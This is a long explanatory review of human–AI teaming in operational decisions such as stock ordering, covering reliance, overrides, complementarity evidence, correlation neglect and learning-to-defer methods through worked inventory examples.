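# Human–AI teaming in operational decisions: when combining people and machines works, and how to test the combination before use

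## How operational decisions are made, and what it means to combine a person with a machine

An operational decision is a choice that an organisation makes repeatedly in its daily running, such as how much to order, what to stock, what to charge, whom to schedule or where to send limited capacity. A supermarket chain must set an order quantity for every product in every shop, often several times a week. There are too many quantities to work out by hand, so software does most of the arithmetic and people keep the right to change the result. Researchers call this arrangement human–AI teaming or human–AI collaboration, whether the software is a decades-old stock formula or an agent built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A firm that pays for both a planner and software has reason to ask whether the two together produce better decisions than either would alone.

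### From data to action

Most of these decisions follow the same steps. A statistical model uses records of past sales, prices, stock levels and holidays to forecast demand, ideally with a probability for each possible level. A second calculation uses the forecast, along with costs and constraints such as shelf space or delivery days, to find the quantity that should earn the most. Software shows this quantity to a planner as a recommendation, meaning a proposed decision that a person may accept or change. The planner's final order goes to the supplier, and the sales that follow are added to the records. If the product sold out, the records leave out what customers would have bought had there been more stock, so the next forecast may be too low.

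*Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (2026), a statement by 42 researchers, practitioners and technology executives, describes this sequence of forecast and calculation as the long-standing norm and criticizes it. Better forecasts do not reliably lead to better decisions. If a product ships in cases of 24, the difference between a forecast of 63.5 units and one of 65.3 hardly matters, but in other problems a small forecasting error can produce a very different plan. Some developers therefore train the forecasting model to reduce the cost of the decisions it leads to, and others skip the separate forecast and generate the plan directly from the data. With either approach, managers still have to choose the objective, check that the assumptions fit the current situation and make exceptions.

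An LLM can contribute at more than one point in a decision. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested two arrangements on 1,320 ordering problems. In one, an LLM estimated demand and a standard stock formula set the order. In the other, the formula proposed an order and the LLM could override it. With Gemini 3 Flash, which is no longer Google's newest model, the second arrangement scored 0.538 on a scale of profit, compared with 0.445 for the formula alone and 0.494 for the LLM alone. The LLM was good at detecting shifts in demand and recognizing seasonal products such as swimwear, but it sometimes treated random noise as a change in demand. The formula was more precise when demand was stable or deliveries took a long time.

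### An ordering example

Suppose a planner orders one product for one week. Each unit sold earns 4, and each unsold unit costs 1. Demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20.

The obvious order is 100, and it is too low, because running out costs more than having stock left. To see by how much, build up the order one unit at a time. An extra unit earns 4 if someone buys it and loses 1 if nobody does. It is worth adding as long as 4 times the chance of selling it exceeds 1 times the chance of being stuck with it. The two sides balance when the chance that demand falls short of the order is

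4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

Operations researchers call this ratio the critical fractile. Baek and colleagues use the same form in their ordering problems, dividing the profit margin by the sum of the margin and the cost of holding a unit. A fractile of 0.8 means the order should cover demand in 80% of weeks. On a bell curve, that point is about 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the order is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117.

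Ordering 117 brings an expected profit of about 372 a week, against 360 for ordering 100, but leaves about 19 units unsold in an average week. The product will still run out in one week in five even if nothing has gone wrong, so a single sell-out or a single week of leftovers is not evidence that 117 was a mistake. The recommended order also depends on the costs entered. If each leftover unit actually costs 2, the fractile falls to two-thirds and the order to about 109.

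### What the planner knows and the software does not have

Now suppose the planner has heard that a promotion starts on Monday, but nobody has entered it in any system. The planner expects it to add 30 units to average demand. The same arithmetic then gives an order of about 147, while the software still recommends 117.

The promotion is private information, meaning something relevant that the person knows and the software has no data on. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, similarly distinguish the public data that an algorithm uses from the private data that only a human can use. Staff scheduling involves a lot of private information. Store managers who review computer-made rotas know about local conditions and what individual employees can do, and *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* notes that this knowledge matters most for new hires.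 The promotion stops being private once somebody enters it in a calendar that feeds the forecast, and software that can use ordinary emails leaves less for the planner to add.

An override is a person's change to what the software recommended or would have done by default, such as a planner changing an order from 117 to 147. The default is whatever happens if nobody acts. In one firm, the order for 117 waits until the planner approves it. In another, it goes out at six o'clock unless someone steps in. The planner's information is equally good in both firms, but if the planner is off sick, the first firm orders nothing and the second orders 117. There are many other ways to share authority between people and software.

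Keeping the order at 117 in the promotion week would be overreliance, which means following machine advice when it is wrong, and would cost about 40 in expected profit. Underreliance means rejecting machine advice when it is right. A planner who cuts the order from 117 to 100 in an ordinary week, perhaps because last week's leftovers are still in the stockroom, makes this error and loses about 12. Such a cut is tempting, and in experiments with this ordering problem, people do tend to order too close to average demand.

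The planner can also be wrong about the promotion. If head office has cancelled it, ordering 147 costs about 19 more than following the recommendation. The override is worth 40 if the promotion is real, so it pays on average as long as the planner is right more than about one time in three. That threshold is low because of the costs in this example. For a product with a thin margin and expensive leftovers, the planner would need to be much surer.

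One habit can produce both overreliance and underreliance. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, hypothesised that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and to keep the weight constant whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Someone who does this relies on the algorithm too little in ordinary weeks, when they have no such information, and too much in the week of the promotion.

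### Alone or together

To find out whether the planner and the software make a good team, a firm needs to measure how well each performs alone and how well they perform together. Augmentation means the person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity means the person with AI does better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call complementarity "synergy". Some writers use "augmentation" more loosely. The *Management Science* article *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* uses it for algorithms that support human decisions instead of replacing the human, without requiring that the decisions improve.

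The two standards can differ widely, as in the ordering example. Suppose one week in ten has a promotion that only the planner knows about, and a planner working alone simply orders what they expect to sell.

| Who decides | Order in an ordinary week | Order in the promotion week | Expected profit over ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 100 | 130 | 3,721 |
| Software alone | 117 | 117 | 3,800 |
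| Planner who always goes halfway between the two | 108.5 | 123.5 | 3,792 |
| Planner who overrides only for the promotion | 117 | 147 | 3,840 |

The planner who always goes halfway earns 71 more than a planner without software, which is augmentation. A firm that compared only those two figures would miss that it could earn slightly more by letting the software place every order. Only the planner who keeps overrides for the promotion achieves complementarity. The ranking also depends on how often promotions occur. With two promotion weeks in ten, the planner who goes halfway earns slightly more than the software, 3,891 against 3,881, without behaving any differently. A result from one product or firm may therefore not hold for another where the planner has private information more or less often.

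In experiments, the average combination has brought augmentation without complementarity, a pattern that *AutoAnalysis* (2026) found again in an October 2026 update of the evidence. There are exceptions, but their interpretation depends on what "alone" meant in the experiment. Baek and colleagues had 69 participants play an ordering game in a classroom. People who received the stock formula's recommendation scored 0.466, and the formula and an LLM without a person scored 0.482. People who saw the LLM's recommendation and reasoning, then chose the order themselves, scored 0.534. That is better than either comparison, but the people in the first group already had the formula's advice and no group ordered without it, so the experiment cannot show how an unaided planner would have done. It is good evidence on what an LLM and a person add to an existing stock system, which most firms already have.

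An older approach, which the psychologist Paul Fitts set out in 1951, lists what people and machines each do better and assigns each task accordingly. Such lists still circulate, with statistical patterns on the machine's side and context on the person's, but they help little with a single decision that needs both, such as how much to order.

### How far firms had gone by late 2026

Two surveys give a rough picture of practice, one from Gartner, a research and advisory firm, and one from Capgemini, a consultancy that also builds and installs systems. Both companies sell advice on the subject.

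Between 11 November and 18 December 2025, Gartner surveyed 243 senior leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Gibson (2026) reported in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* that 83% of the organisations had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning, including with AI. But Gartner predicts that by 2030 only 5% of organisations with some form of planning automation will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. It sees more room for automation in replenishment and order prioritisation than in designing the supply network or setting inventory policy. A separate survey of 140 supply chain leaders, which Gartner (2026) published in May, also suggests that change will be gradual, since only 17% of organisations were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes and workflows.

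Capgemini surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries. According to the trade publication MHL News, 22% of their organisations had piloted or implemented AI agents in the supply chain, up from 16% in 2025. But the share expecting fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% to 25%, and 84% said that people must keep the authority to validate AI-generated decisions.

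Gartner and Capgemini both have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Gartner is paid to help clients build up the skills, data and governance that it advises them to have before expanding AI, and Capgemini has a similar interest in concluding that agents are spreading but need careful execution. The category "piloted or implemented" combines trials in one warehouse with full use across a company. The samples also lean towards large firms. Capgemini Research Institute's *New-generation supply chain* (2025), the previous year's edition, covered only organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The published figures cover spending, plans and opinions, but not how many recommendations planners received in a week or how many they changed.

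Still, the low figures for autonomy fit what Baek and colleagues describe as the core of modern inventory management, where software recommends an action and a human expert makes the final decision. Software can have a large influence even when few decisions are fully automated. A planner who approves the recommended 117 without checking it has left the decision to the software, even if a survey would count it as a human one.

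## When the combination beats both the person and the machine

### What experiments found on average

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different units, the meta-analysis converted every difference to Hedges' g. A g of 0.5 means one group's average was half a standard deviation above the other's.

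People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, which is augmentation. But the combination underperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so on average it would have been better to use only the stronger one. Augmentation is also an easy standard to meet because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes, people can improve on their own results simply by copying a more accurate AI, which raises the question of why they are involved at all.

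The average hides a sharp split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of -0.54. One set of experiments in the sample shows both outcomes with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
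| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the combinations they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so this judgment mattered a great deal. Their explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

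Tasks in which people chose among set options showed losses (g = -0.27), while tasks in which they created something, such as text or images, showed a gain (g = 0.19) that could have been due to chance. Operational decisions such as choosing a price or a supplier are much closer to the first kind of task. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference. Results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular firm.

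These experiments used older, mostly non-generative AI, and mostly laboratory tasks. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. It estimates augmentation at 0.53 and complementarity at -0.35 (-0.20 without outlying experiments), based on 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers. Newer AI has therefore not reversed the pattern, at least in published experiments.

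The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, since only 171 of the comparisons measured the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the authors' final checks covered 30 papers at each stage. The update excludes simple predictive models, which leaves out much of the software that firms use to set orders and prices. Its most useful new finding for firms is that combinations did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That is a correlation from an exploratory analysis, and the 2024 meta-analysis had only three experiments that divided tasks this way. In Baek and colleagues' classroom ordering game, people with an LLM beat the automated methods. That game is closer to operations than most of the evidence in either synthesis.

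### What happens when the two disagree

When a person and an AI give the same answer, the final decision is usually that answer, so any gain from combining them has to come mainly from cases where they disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state this as an exact condition for yes-or-no decisions.

If the person changes the AI's decision only when the two disagree, the pair's results differ from those of the AI alone only where the person overrode it. Each correct override adds one right answer and each mistaken override removes one, so the pair beats the AI only if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. Likewise, the pair beats the person alone only if following the AI corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Both conditions must hold for complementarity, which means the pair beats both the person and the AI.

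Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical data sets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final diagnosis. In one, radiologists classified knee injuries from scans with a simulated AI. They overrode it 440 times, 202 correctly and 238 mistakenly. Their final accuracy was 77%, slightly above the 76% they managed alone but below the AI's 80%. In another, endoscopists assessed video clips of growths in the bowel with a real AI tool. They overrode it 1,205 times, 954 of them correctly. With the AI, their accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone.

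The combination beat both the clinicians and the AI in three of the seven data sets. The clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI in those three, and the AI was more accurate in the other four, which fits the split in the meta-analysis. The counts from the four failures suggest that clinicians lost accuracy through underreliance, meaning they rejected good advice. The radiologists kept their original answer in 440 of 507 disagreements with the AI, and clinicians in the other three failures did so more than two-thirds of the time. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

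For an order or a price, counting right and wrong overrides is not enough, because gains and losses differ in size. In the ordering example, a planner who was right about promotions only four times in ten would still gain from overriding.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Why would someone make worse use of advice that contains real information? Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer one explanation. In their model, a person has some evidence about an uncertain number, such as next week's demand, and then sees an AI's estimate of it. The effect of showing the estimate is the difference between two quantities:

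effect of the advice = marginal value of the AI's information - penalty for misusing it

The marginal value of an AI's estimate is the improvement a perfect user would get by adding it to the information they already had. It can be much smaller than the value of the AI alone, because even an accurate AI may give an expert little new information. It can also be larger. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases while raising false alarms for 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them is consulted and raises an alarm, the patient's chance of having the disease is 6.5%. If both raise an alarm using separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

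If both alarms came from the same laboratory result, however, 83.1% would be far too high. Treating two such opinions as independent is called correlation neglect, the form of misuse studied in the model. A planner makes this mistake if last week's strong sales raise both their own estimate and the software's, and they take the software's higher figure as additional evidence of strong demand.

How much this matters depends on information overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has, which Amin and colleagues write as λ. If the AI's estimate combines ten equally informative facts and the planner has already seen eight of them, λ is 0.8.

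The model measures the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Let τ_0 be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. A person who neglects correlation averages the three sources in proportion to their precisions. The expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

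The first term is the error that would remain if all the evidence were separate. The second arises because shared evidence makes the person and the AI err in the same direction. Their errors have a covariance of λ/τ_H and are weighted by τ_H/T and τ_A/T. The second term is twice the product of the covariance and the two weights, which is 2λτ_A/T².

With τ_0 = 1, τ_H = 4 and λ = 0.8, the person alone has an expected error of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.200. With an AI of precision 1, T is 6 and the pair's error is 1/6 + 1.6/36, or 0.211. The table gives the same calculation for stronger AIs, along with the error of a person who uses the advice perfectly.

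| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person who neglects correlation, with AI | Perfect user, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.211 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.167 |

At a precision of 1, the advice does harm. The person already has four-fifths of the AI's evidence, so the marginal value of the advice is only 0.002, while the penalty for misusing it is 0.013. At a precision of 4, the marginal value rises to 0.016 and the penalty falls to 0.006, so the pair does better than either alone. At 5, the marginal value is 0.033 and the penalty is 0.013, so the advice still helps the person, but the AI would do better alone.

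With these numbers, advice helps only when the AI's precision is above 3, and the AI alone is best above about 4.36. The pair is best only in this narrow range, which depends on the overlap. If λ is below 0.5, even a weak AI helps someone who neglects correlation. If λ is above 0.9, the pair is never best, and the firm should use whichever of the two is more accurate.

A weak system can therefore worsen the decisions of experienced staff who already look at the same data. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which AI predictions sometimes worsened radiologists' diagnoses, but they leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. The model simplifies by assuming that people correctly judge how reliable they and the AI are, and that their only mistake is to double-count shared information. Squared error also treats ordering 20 units too many and 20 too few as equally bad, even when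 a lost sale costs more than a leftover.

### Does the machine win in the end?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable because, as AI improves, it eventually does better alone. That conclusion assumes that people keep neglecting correlation. In the model, a perfect user never does worse than the AI. At a precision of 4.5, for example, the error is 0.182 for the AI alone, 0.185 for a person who neglects correlation, and 0.177 for a perfect user.

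Most experiments gave people little chance to learn to use AI better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only 10 of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

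The complementarity estimate was 0.12 for studies with feedback and -0.17 for those without it, though the difference was uncertain. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 where people also got feedback and a loss of 0.31 where they did not. This makes sense if people need to check explanations against results before they can tell which ones to believe. But only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback, and no study varied feedback experimentally. In three experiments with data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a more accurate AI when they had informative signals to learn from. Learning to defer is useful because it brings the pair's performance closer to the AI's, but it does not by itself make the pair better than the AI.

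Planners make far more than 30 decisions, so they have more chances to learn than most of these participants did. But their feedback is much worse, because even a correct order sometimes sells out, and a planner who sees the empty shelf may conclude the software was wrong.

Learning also has a limit in the model, because it cannot give the person information that the AI lacks. With an overlap of 0.8, an AI with a precision of 5 has all the person's evidence and more, so even a perfect user can only match it. In this example, the pair is best up to an AI precision of 4.36, and perfect use would raise that limit only to 5.

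The claim of inevitability also assumes that the AI can keep gaining relevant evidence, which is more doubtful for many firms. Suppose that λ is 0.4 and that all the data the software can reach would give it a precision of at most 5. Half of the person's evidence is then out of the software's reach. The AI alone would become the best choice only at a precision of about 7.4, which it cannot reach. At a precision of 5, the pair has an error of 0.140 and the AI alone has an error of 0.167, even though the person still double-counts.

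A better algorithm working on the same records would not remove that advantage, but a new data source could. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly stable as AI improves, as long as it draws on the same information, and changes when more information becomes available or people start looking at different things. A firm could move towards automation without buying a better model by giving the ordering system its planners' private information. It could also lower the overlap by asking planners to spend less time rereading sales charts and more time talking to customers.

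### Where a gain can come from

The person and the AI must differ in some useful way for the pair to have an advantage. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) identifies two sources of such differences: information asymmetry, where each side has access to different facts, and capability asymmetry, where they have the same facts but are good at different things.

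They tested each source in an experiment. In the first, participants estimated house prices with advice from an AI trained on tables of data, and they could see a photograph of each house, which the AI could not. In the second, participants classified images with help from AI models whose strengths differed from theirs to varying degrees. Differences in information and in strengths both increased the potential gain from teaming, and the teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone.

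Hemmer and colleagues also separate the gain available to the team from the gain it achieves, and divide each into two parts. One part comes from using the better of the person's and the machine's answers in each case, and the other from reaching an answer better than both.

The ordering example contains both parts. Over ten weeks with one promotion, the software alone earns 3,800. In the promotion week, the planner's order of 130 is better than the software's 117, and using the better order each week earns 3,828. But the best order that week is 147, which neither would have chosen. It combines the planner's knowledge of the promotion with the software's extra stock to guard against running out, and it brings the total to 3,840. Of the 40 gained over the software alone, 28 comes from choosing the better of the two orders and 12 from this combination. A screen with only "accept" and "use my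 number" buttons could capture the 28, but would leave the planner to work out the combined order.

### Why confidence is not enough

How is anyone to know which side is right in a given case? One obvious rule is to follow whichever is more confident. Suppose a planner and the software each estimate the chance that 35 products will sell out:

| Number of products | Planner's estimate | Software's estimate | Did they sell out? |
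|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

Both sets of estimates are calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time and events given a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. If the person and the machine each predict a sell-out whenever their estimate is above half, each gets 30 products right. Following whichever is more confident gets 27 right, fewer than either alone, because confidence is misleading when they disagree. Averaging the two percentages does no better.

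Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions does worse than the least accurate party in some situations, unless it almost always follows the same party. The only exception is complete certainty. If a calibrated forecaster gives a chance of exactly 0 or 100%, following that forecast is always safe, whatever the other party predicts. A firm could therefore let the software decide by default and let people step in only for obvious errors, such as an order for a product that the supplier has discontinued. The exception does not cover a planner who is 95% sure, because the planner may be right less often than that when the software disagrees.

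The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not imply that combining usually fails. It also applies only to rules that use nothing but the two probabilities, while a planner can look at the reasons behind a forecast. Peng and colleagues note that methods for combining predictions succeed when the errors are independent or when there is a record of how the predictions relate to the outcomes. In the table above, such a record would show that products never sell out when the planner and the software disagree. A rule based on that pattern gets 33 of the 35 right using the same estimates.

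A firm can build such a record if planners write down their own forecasts before they see the software's. The firm could also use the record to roughly estimate information overlap, which in Amin and colleagues' model is the slope of a regression of the AI's errors on the person's. Separate accuracy scores for planners and software are easier to collect, but they provide neither the record nor the estimate.

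There is little reason to expect people and models to make usefully different errors by default. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions that the correlation between human and model errors must meet for a reliable gain, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had only limited effect.

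### From general principles to a worthwhile gain

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, treat combining people and machines as a problem of organising a team. Their framework covers reasoning, memory and attention, and the governance that links them. In a replenishment department, for example, software might monitor every product for unusual sales and retrieve records of earlier promotions, while planners investigate the unusual cases, set the objectives and take responsibility for the consequences. They also call for explicit rules on who decides when people and software disagree, and for joint training before people rely on the system.

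This checklist is useful, but it isn't enough to predict whether a particular team will beat its members. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes. They also name classification, prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty as the most promising tasks for teams. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis in support of their account, although it found an average loss on decision tasks. Their advice makes more sense under the condition they set, that people and AI make different errors that can offset each other.

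Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that both this framework and the account of Hemmer and colleagues are too general, because neither sets out how a team should reconcile conflicting inputs. They also object to treating complementarity as the goal in itself. Complementarity is a yes-or-no test, so a team can pass it by a negligible margin, or even when both members are poor at the task. An average gain can also hide losses for particular groups of cases. Because the test requires known outcomes, a planner cannot use it to decide whether to trust a new recommendation.

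Their most practical objection is that the combination's gains may not cover the cost of the person's time. In the ordering example, the planner who overrides only for promotions earns 40 more than the software over ten weeks, or 4 a week for that product. If finding out about promotions takes time worth more than 4 a week, the firm is better off letting the software order alone, even though the pair makes better decisions. A planner who checks one list of promotions for 200 products can easily cover the cost, while one who reviews all 200 orders every week may not.

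## Dividing the decision between person and machine

When a firm divides authority between people and software, it chooses which decisions reach the planner and what happens to the rest. One planner may check a single list of promotions while another, with the same knowledge and software, reviews all 200 orders.

### Four ways to share authority

Most firms use some version of four arrangements, shown here for a planner and an ordering system.

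| Arrangement | Ordinary order | Unusual order | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises and the person decides | The planner approves it | The planner may spot it while approving | No order goes out |
| The machine acts unless overridden | The software sends it | The planner must spot it without a prompt | The software's order goes out |
| The machine passes on selected cases | The software sends it | The software must spot it and hold it for the planner | Ordinary orders go out and the others wait |
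| The machine acts under periodic guidance | The software sends it | The software handles it, following any general instructions | The software's order goes out |

Advice takes some of the planner's time on every order. The other three arrangements save most of that time, but they rely on somebody or something to spot the exceptions. LLMs have made guidance more practical, because a planner can write an instruction such as "order more coats from September" in ordinary language. A firm can also mix arrangements, for example by letting software reorder toothpaste and asking a buyer to approve every order for a new product.

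The formal arrangement may differ from what happens in practice. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) places these relationships on a scale from "Pure Human" to "Pure AI". In a "Centaur" arrangement, people lead and AI contributes. In a "Minotaur" arrangement, AI drives the decision while people supervise, handle exceptions or keep a formal right to override. Jadad warns that a firm can slide from Centaur to Minotaur as the system improves and people challenge it less, while job titles and signatures stay the same. The planner who approves orders unchecked is a simple example. The framework is conceptual and has no data on how often this slide happens.

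The breadth of a job also affects how much of it a firm can safely leave to software. *MerchantBench*, a benchmark from July 2026, simulates a year of running an online shop, including suppliers, cash flow and delayed customer outcomes. Across 48 runs with eight LLMs, the best set-up ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Setting the weekly order for one product is a much narrower job, and software has done it for decades.

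### When to pass a case on

Deferral is a rule by which the software passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. To see when this pays, suppose the software's decision on one case has an expected error cost of 40, meaning the average loss from its mistakes on cases like this. A person's decision would have an expected error cost of 25, and the review would take time worth 10. Passing the case on costs 25 + 10 = 35, so the firm saves 5. In general, the software should pass a case on when

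machine's expected error cost > person's expected error cost + cost of review.

If the review cost 20, the software should keep the case, even though the person would make the better decision. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the same condition for consulting any expert, human or machine: the expected reduction in loss must exceed the expert's fee.

Sending the person the cases where the software is likely to do worst ignores whether the person would do any better. In the table below, each review costs 10, and case A is the one just described.

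| Case | Software's expected error cost | Person's expected error cost | Saving from passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 55 | -5 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| D | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| E | 12 | 6 | -4 |

With enough reviewers, the firm should send A, C and D for review, which saves 28. If there is time for only two reviews, it should rank the cases by saving and send C and D, which saves 23. Case A then stays with the software, although a review would be worth more than it costs. The shortcut would pick B and A, the two cases with the highest software error costs, and save nothing overall. If some reviews take much longer than others, the firm should rank the cases by saving per minute of review time.

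Limited reviewer time works like a higher price for each review. Charging 16 per review instead of 10 would also select C and D, because the extra 6 reflects the value of the case the reviewer could have taken instead. The right price changes during the day as cases arrive and reviewers get through them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for an LLM backed by a limited number of experts, where the cost of sending a case to an expert depends on the state of the queue. The system has to learn how accurate the LLM is at each level of confidence, using feedback that arrives late and covers only the cases it sent to experts.

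### Learning the rule from past cases

A firm rarely knows these expected costs, but it can estimate them from past cases if its records include both the person's decision and the outcome. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced this approach, which machine-learning researchers call learning to defer.

Earlier methods let a model decline to answer in return for a fixed penalty, which amounts to assuming that whoever takes over is equally good at every case. Madras and colleagues replaced the penalty with the person's own loss on each case. Let s be 1 if the software passes the case on and 0 if it decides. Training then aims to minimise the total, over all cases, of

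(1 - s) × software's loss + s × person's loss.

They illustrate the difference with software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. Under a fixed penalty, the software would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the software should decide despite its low confidence.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the best rule for tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong and sending a case to a person carries no penalty. The software should pass a case to the person when the person is at least as likely to be right about it as the software's best answer is.

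They also found a way to train a model to follow this rule. A model that chooses among ten answers gets an eleventh output, "pass it on". Training rewards the model for giving the correct answer on every example, and also for passing the case on in examples the expert got right. Suppose the model's best answer for some type of case is right 70% of the time and the expert is right 80% of the time. An ideally trained model would score that answer at 0.7/1.8, or 0.39, and "pass it on" at 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, so it would pass the case on.

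A simple model can specialise if it learns its forecasts and its deferral rule together. For example, a firm's buyers may already forecast fashion well, while its forecasting model is too simple to fit both fashion and groceries. If the model is trained without regard to the buyers, it may compromise between the two and forecast both badly. With joint training, it can fit groceries alone and leave fashion to the buyers.

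Both papers tested their methods largely on simulated people. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. Mozannar and Sontag also used mostly synthetic experts, along with a collection of image labels made by people. These tests show that the methods work when people behave as simulated, which is a much weaker result than success with real staff.

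### What a deferral rule can miss

A deferral rule can use only the data available to the software. In the ordering example, no system records the promotion, so the software cannot distinguish the promotion week from any other. It can pass either every week to the planner or none. Because the software alone earns more over the ten weeks than the planner alone, the best rule is to pass none. The firm then misses the gain of up to 40 that the planner's knowledge of the promotion could bring. Mozannar and Sontag recognise that an expert may have information the software lacks, and that the software has to decide when to defer without it.

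The software could use a clue in the data to decide when to defer to the planner. If promotions usually start in the first week of the month, for instance, it could leave those weeks to the planner. Without such a clue, the firm needs an arrangement that lets the planner step in without being asked.

Deferral also uses only one party's decision, even when the best decision may need information from both. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes software that has a patient's vital signs and an expert who knows the patient's history. A rule that picks one of their predictions never combines the two kinds of information, so a model that does can be more accurate. In the promotion week, handing the order to the planner earns only 28 of the possible 40. If the planner tells the software about the promotion, the software can calculate the best order and earn the full 40. Answering "Is there a promotion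 next week?" may also take less time than reviewing an order.

The timing of a handover also matters, because one order affects the next. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) points out that earlier methods considered only immediate outcomes, although a decision to defer can change results much later. If a product takes four weeks to arrive, a planner who takes over after it has sold out cannot undo last month's small order, so the software may need to pass the case on while there is still plenty of stock.

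The best-known weakness of standard learning to defer is that it treats the person as fixed. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box". *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) notes that this also assumes the person does not learn.

People's accuracy can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A rule based on their average accuracy would send them too few cases early and too many later. The paper also reports nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple images fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, even though all nine had passed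 the attention checks.

Their own method updates the deferral rule using the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. It outperformed the standard method on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts. To use it, a firm would need to find out quickly whether each decision was right. The firm may not know for weeks whether a planner's order was good, which is too slow to detect tiredness in one afternoon.

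The rule may also change how people work. A planner who used to see every order and now sees only the difficult ones might get better at those or lose touch with ordinary demand. A firm cannot tell which from records made before the change, so it would have to observe planners working under the new rule.

### Sharing a decision between a formula and an LLM

Baek and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the same ordering decision between a formula, an LLM and a person. To compare the methods that don't involve a person, they built InventoryBench, a public benchmark of 1,320 ordering problems. In 720 of these, demand is synthetic, with patterns such as sudden jumps and gradual trends. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M. Each problem starts with no stock and five past demand figures, then runs for about a year.

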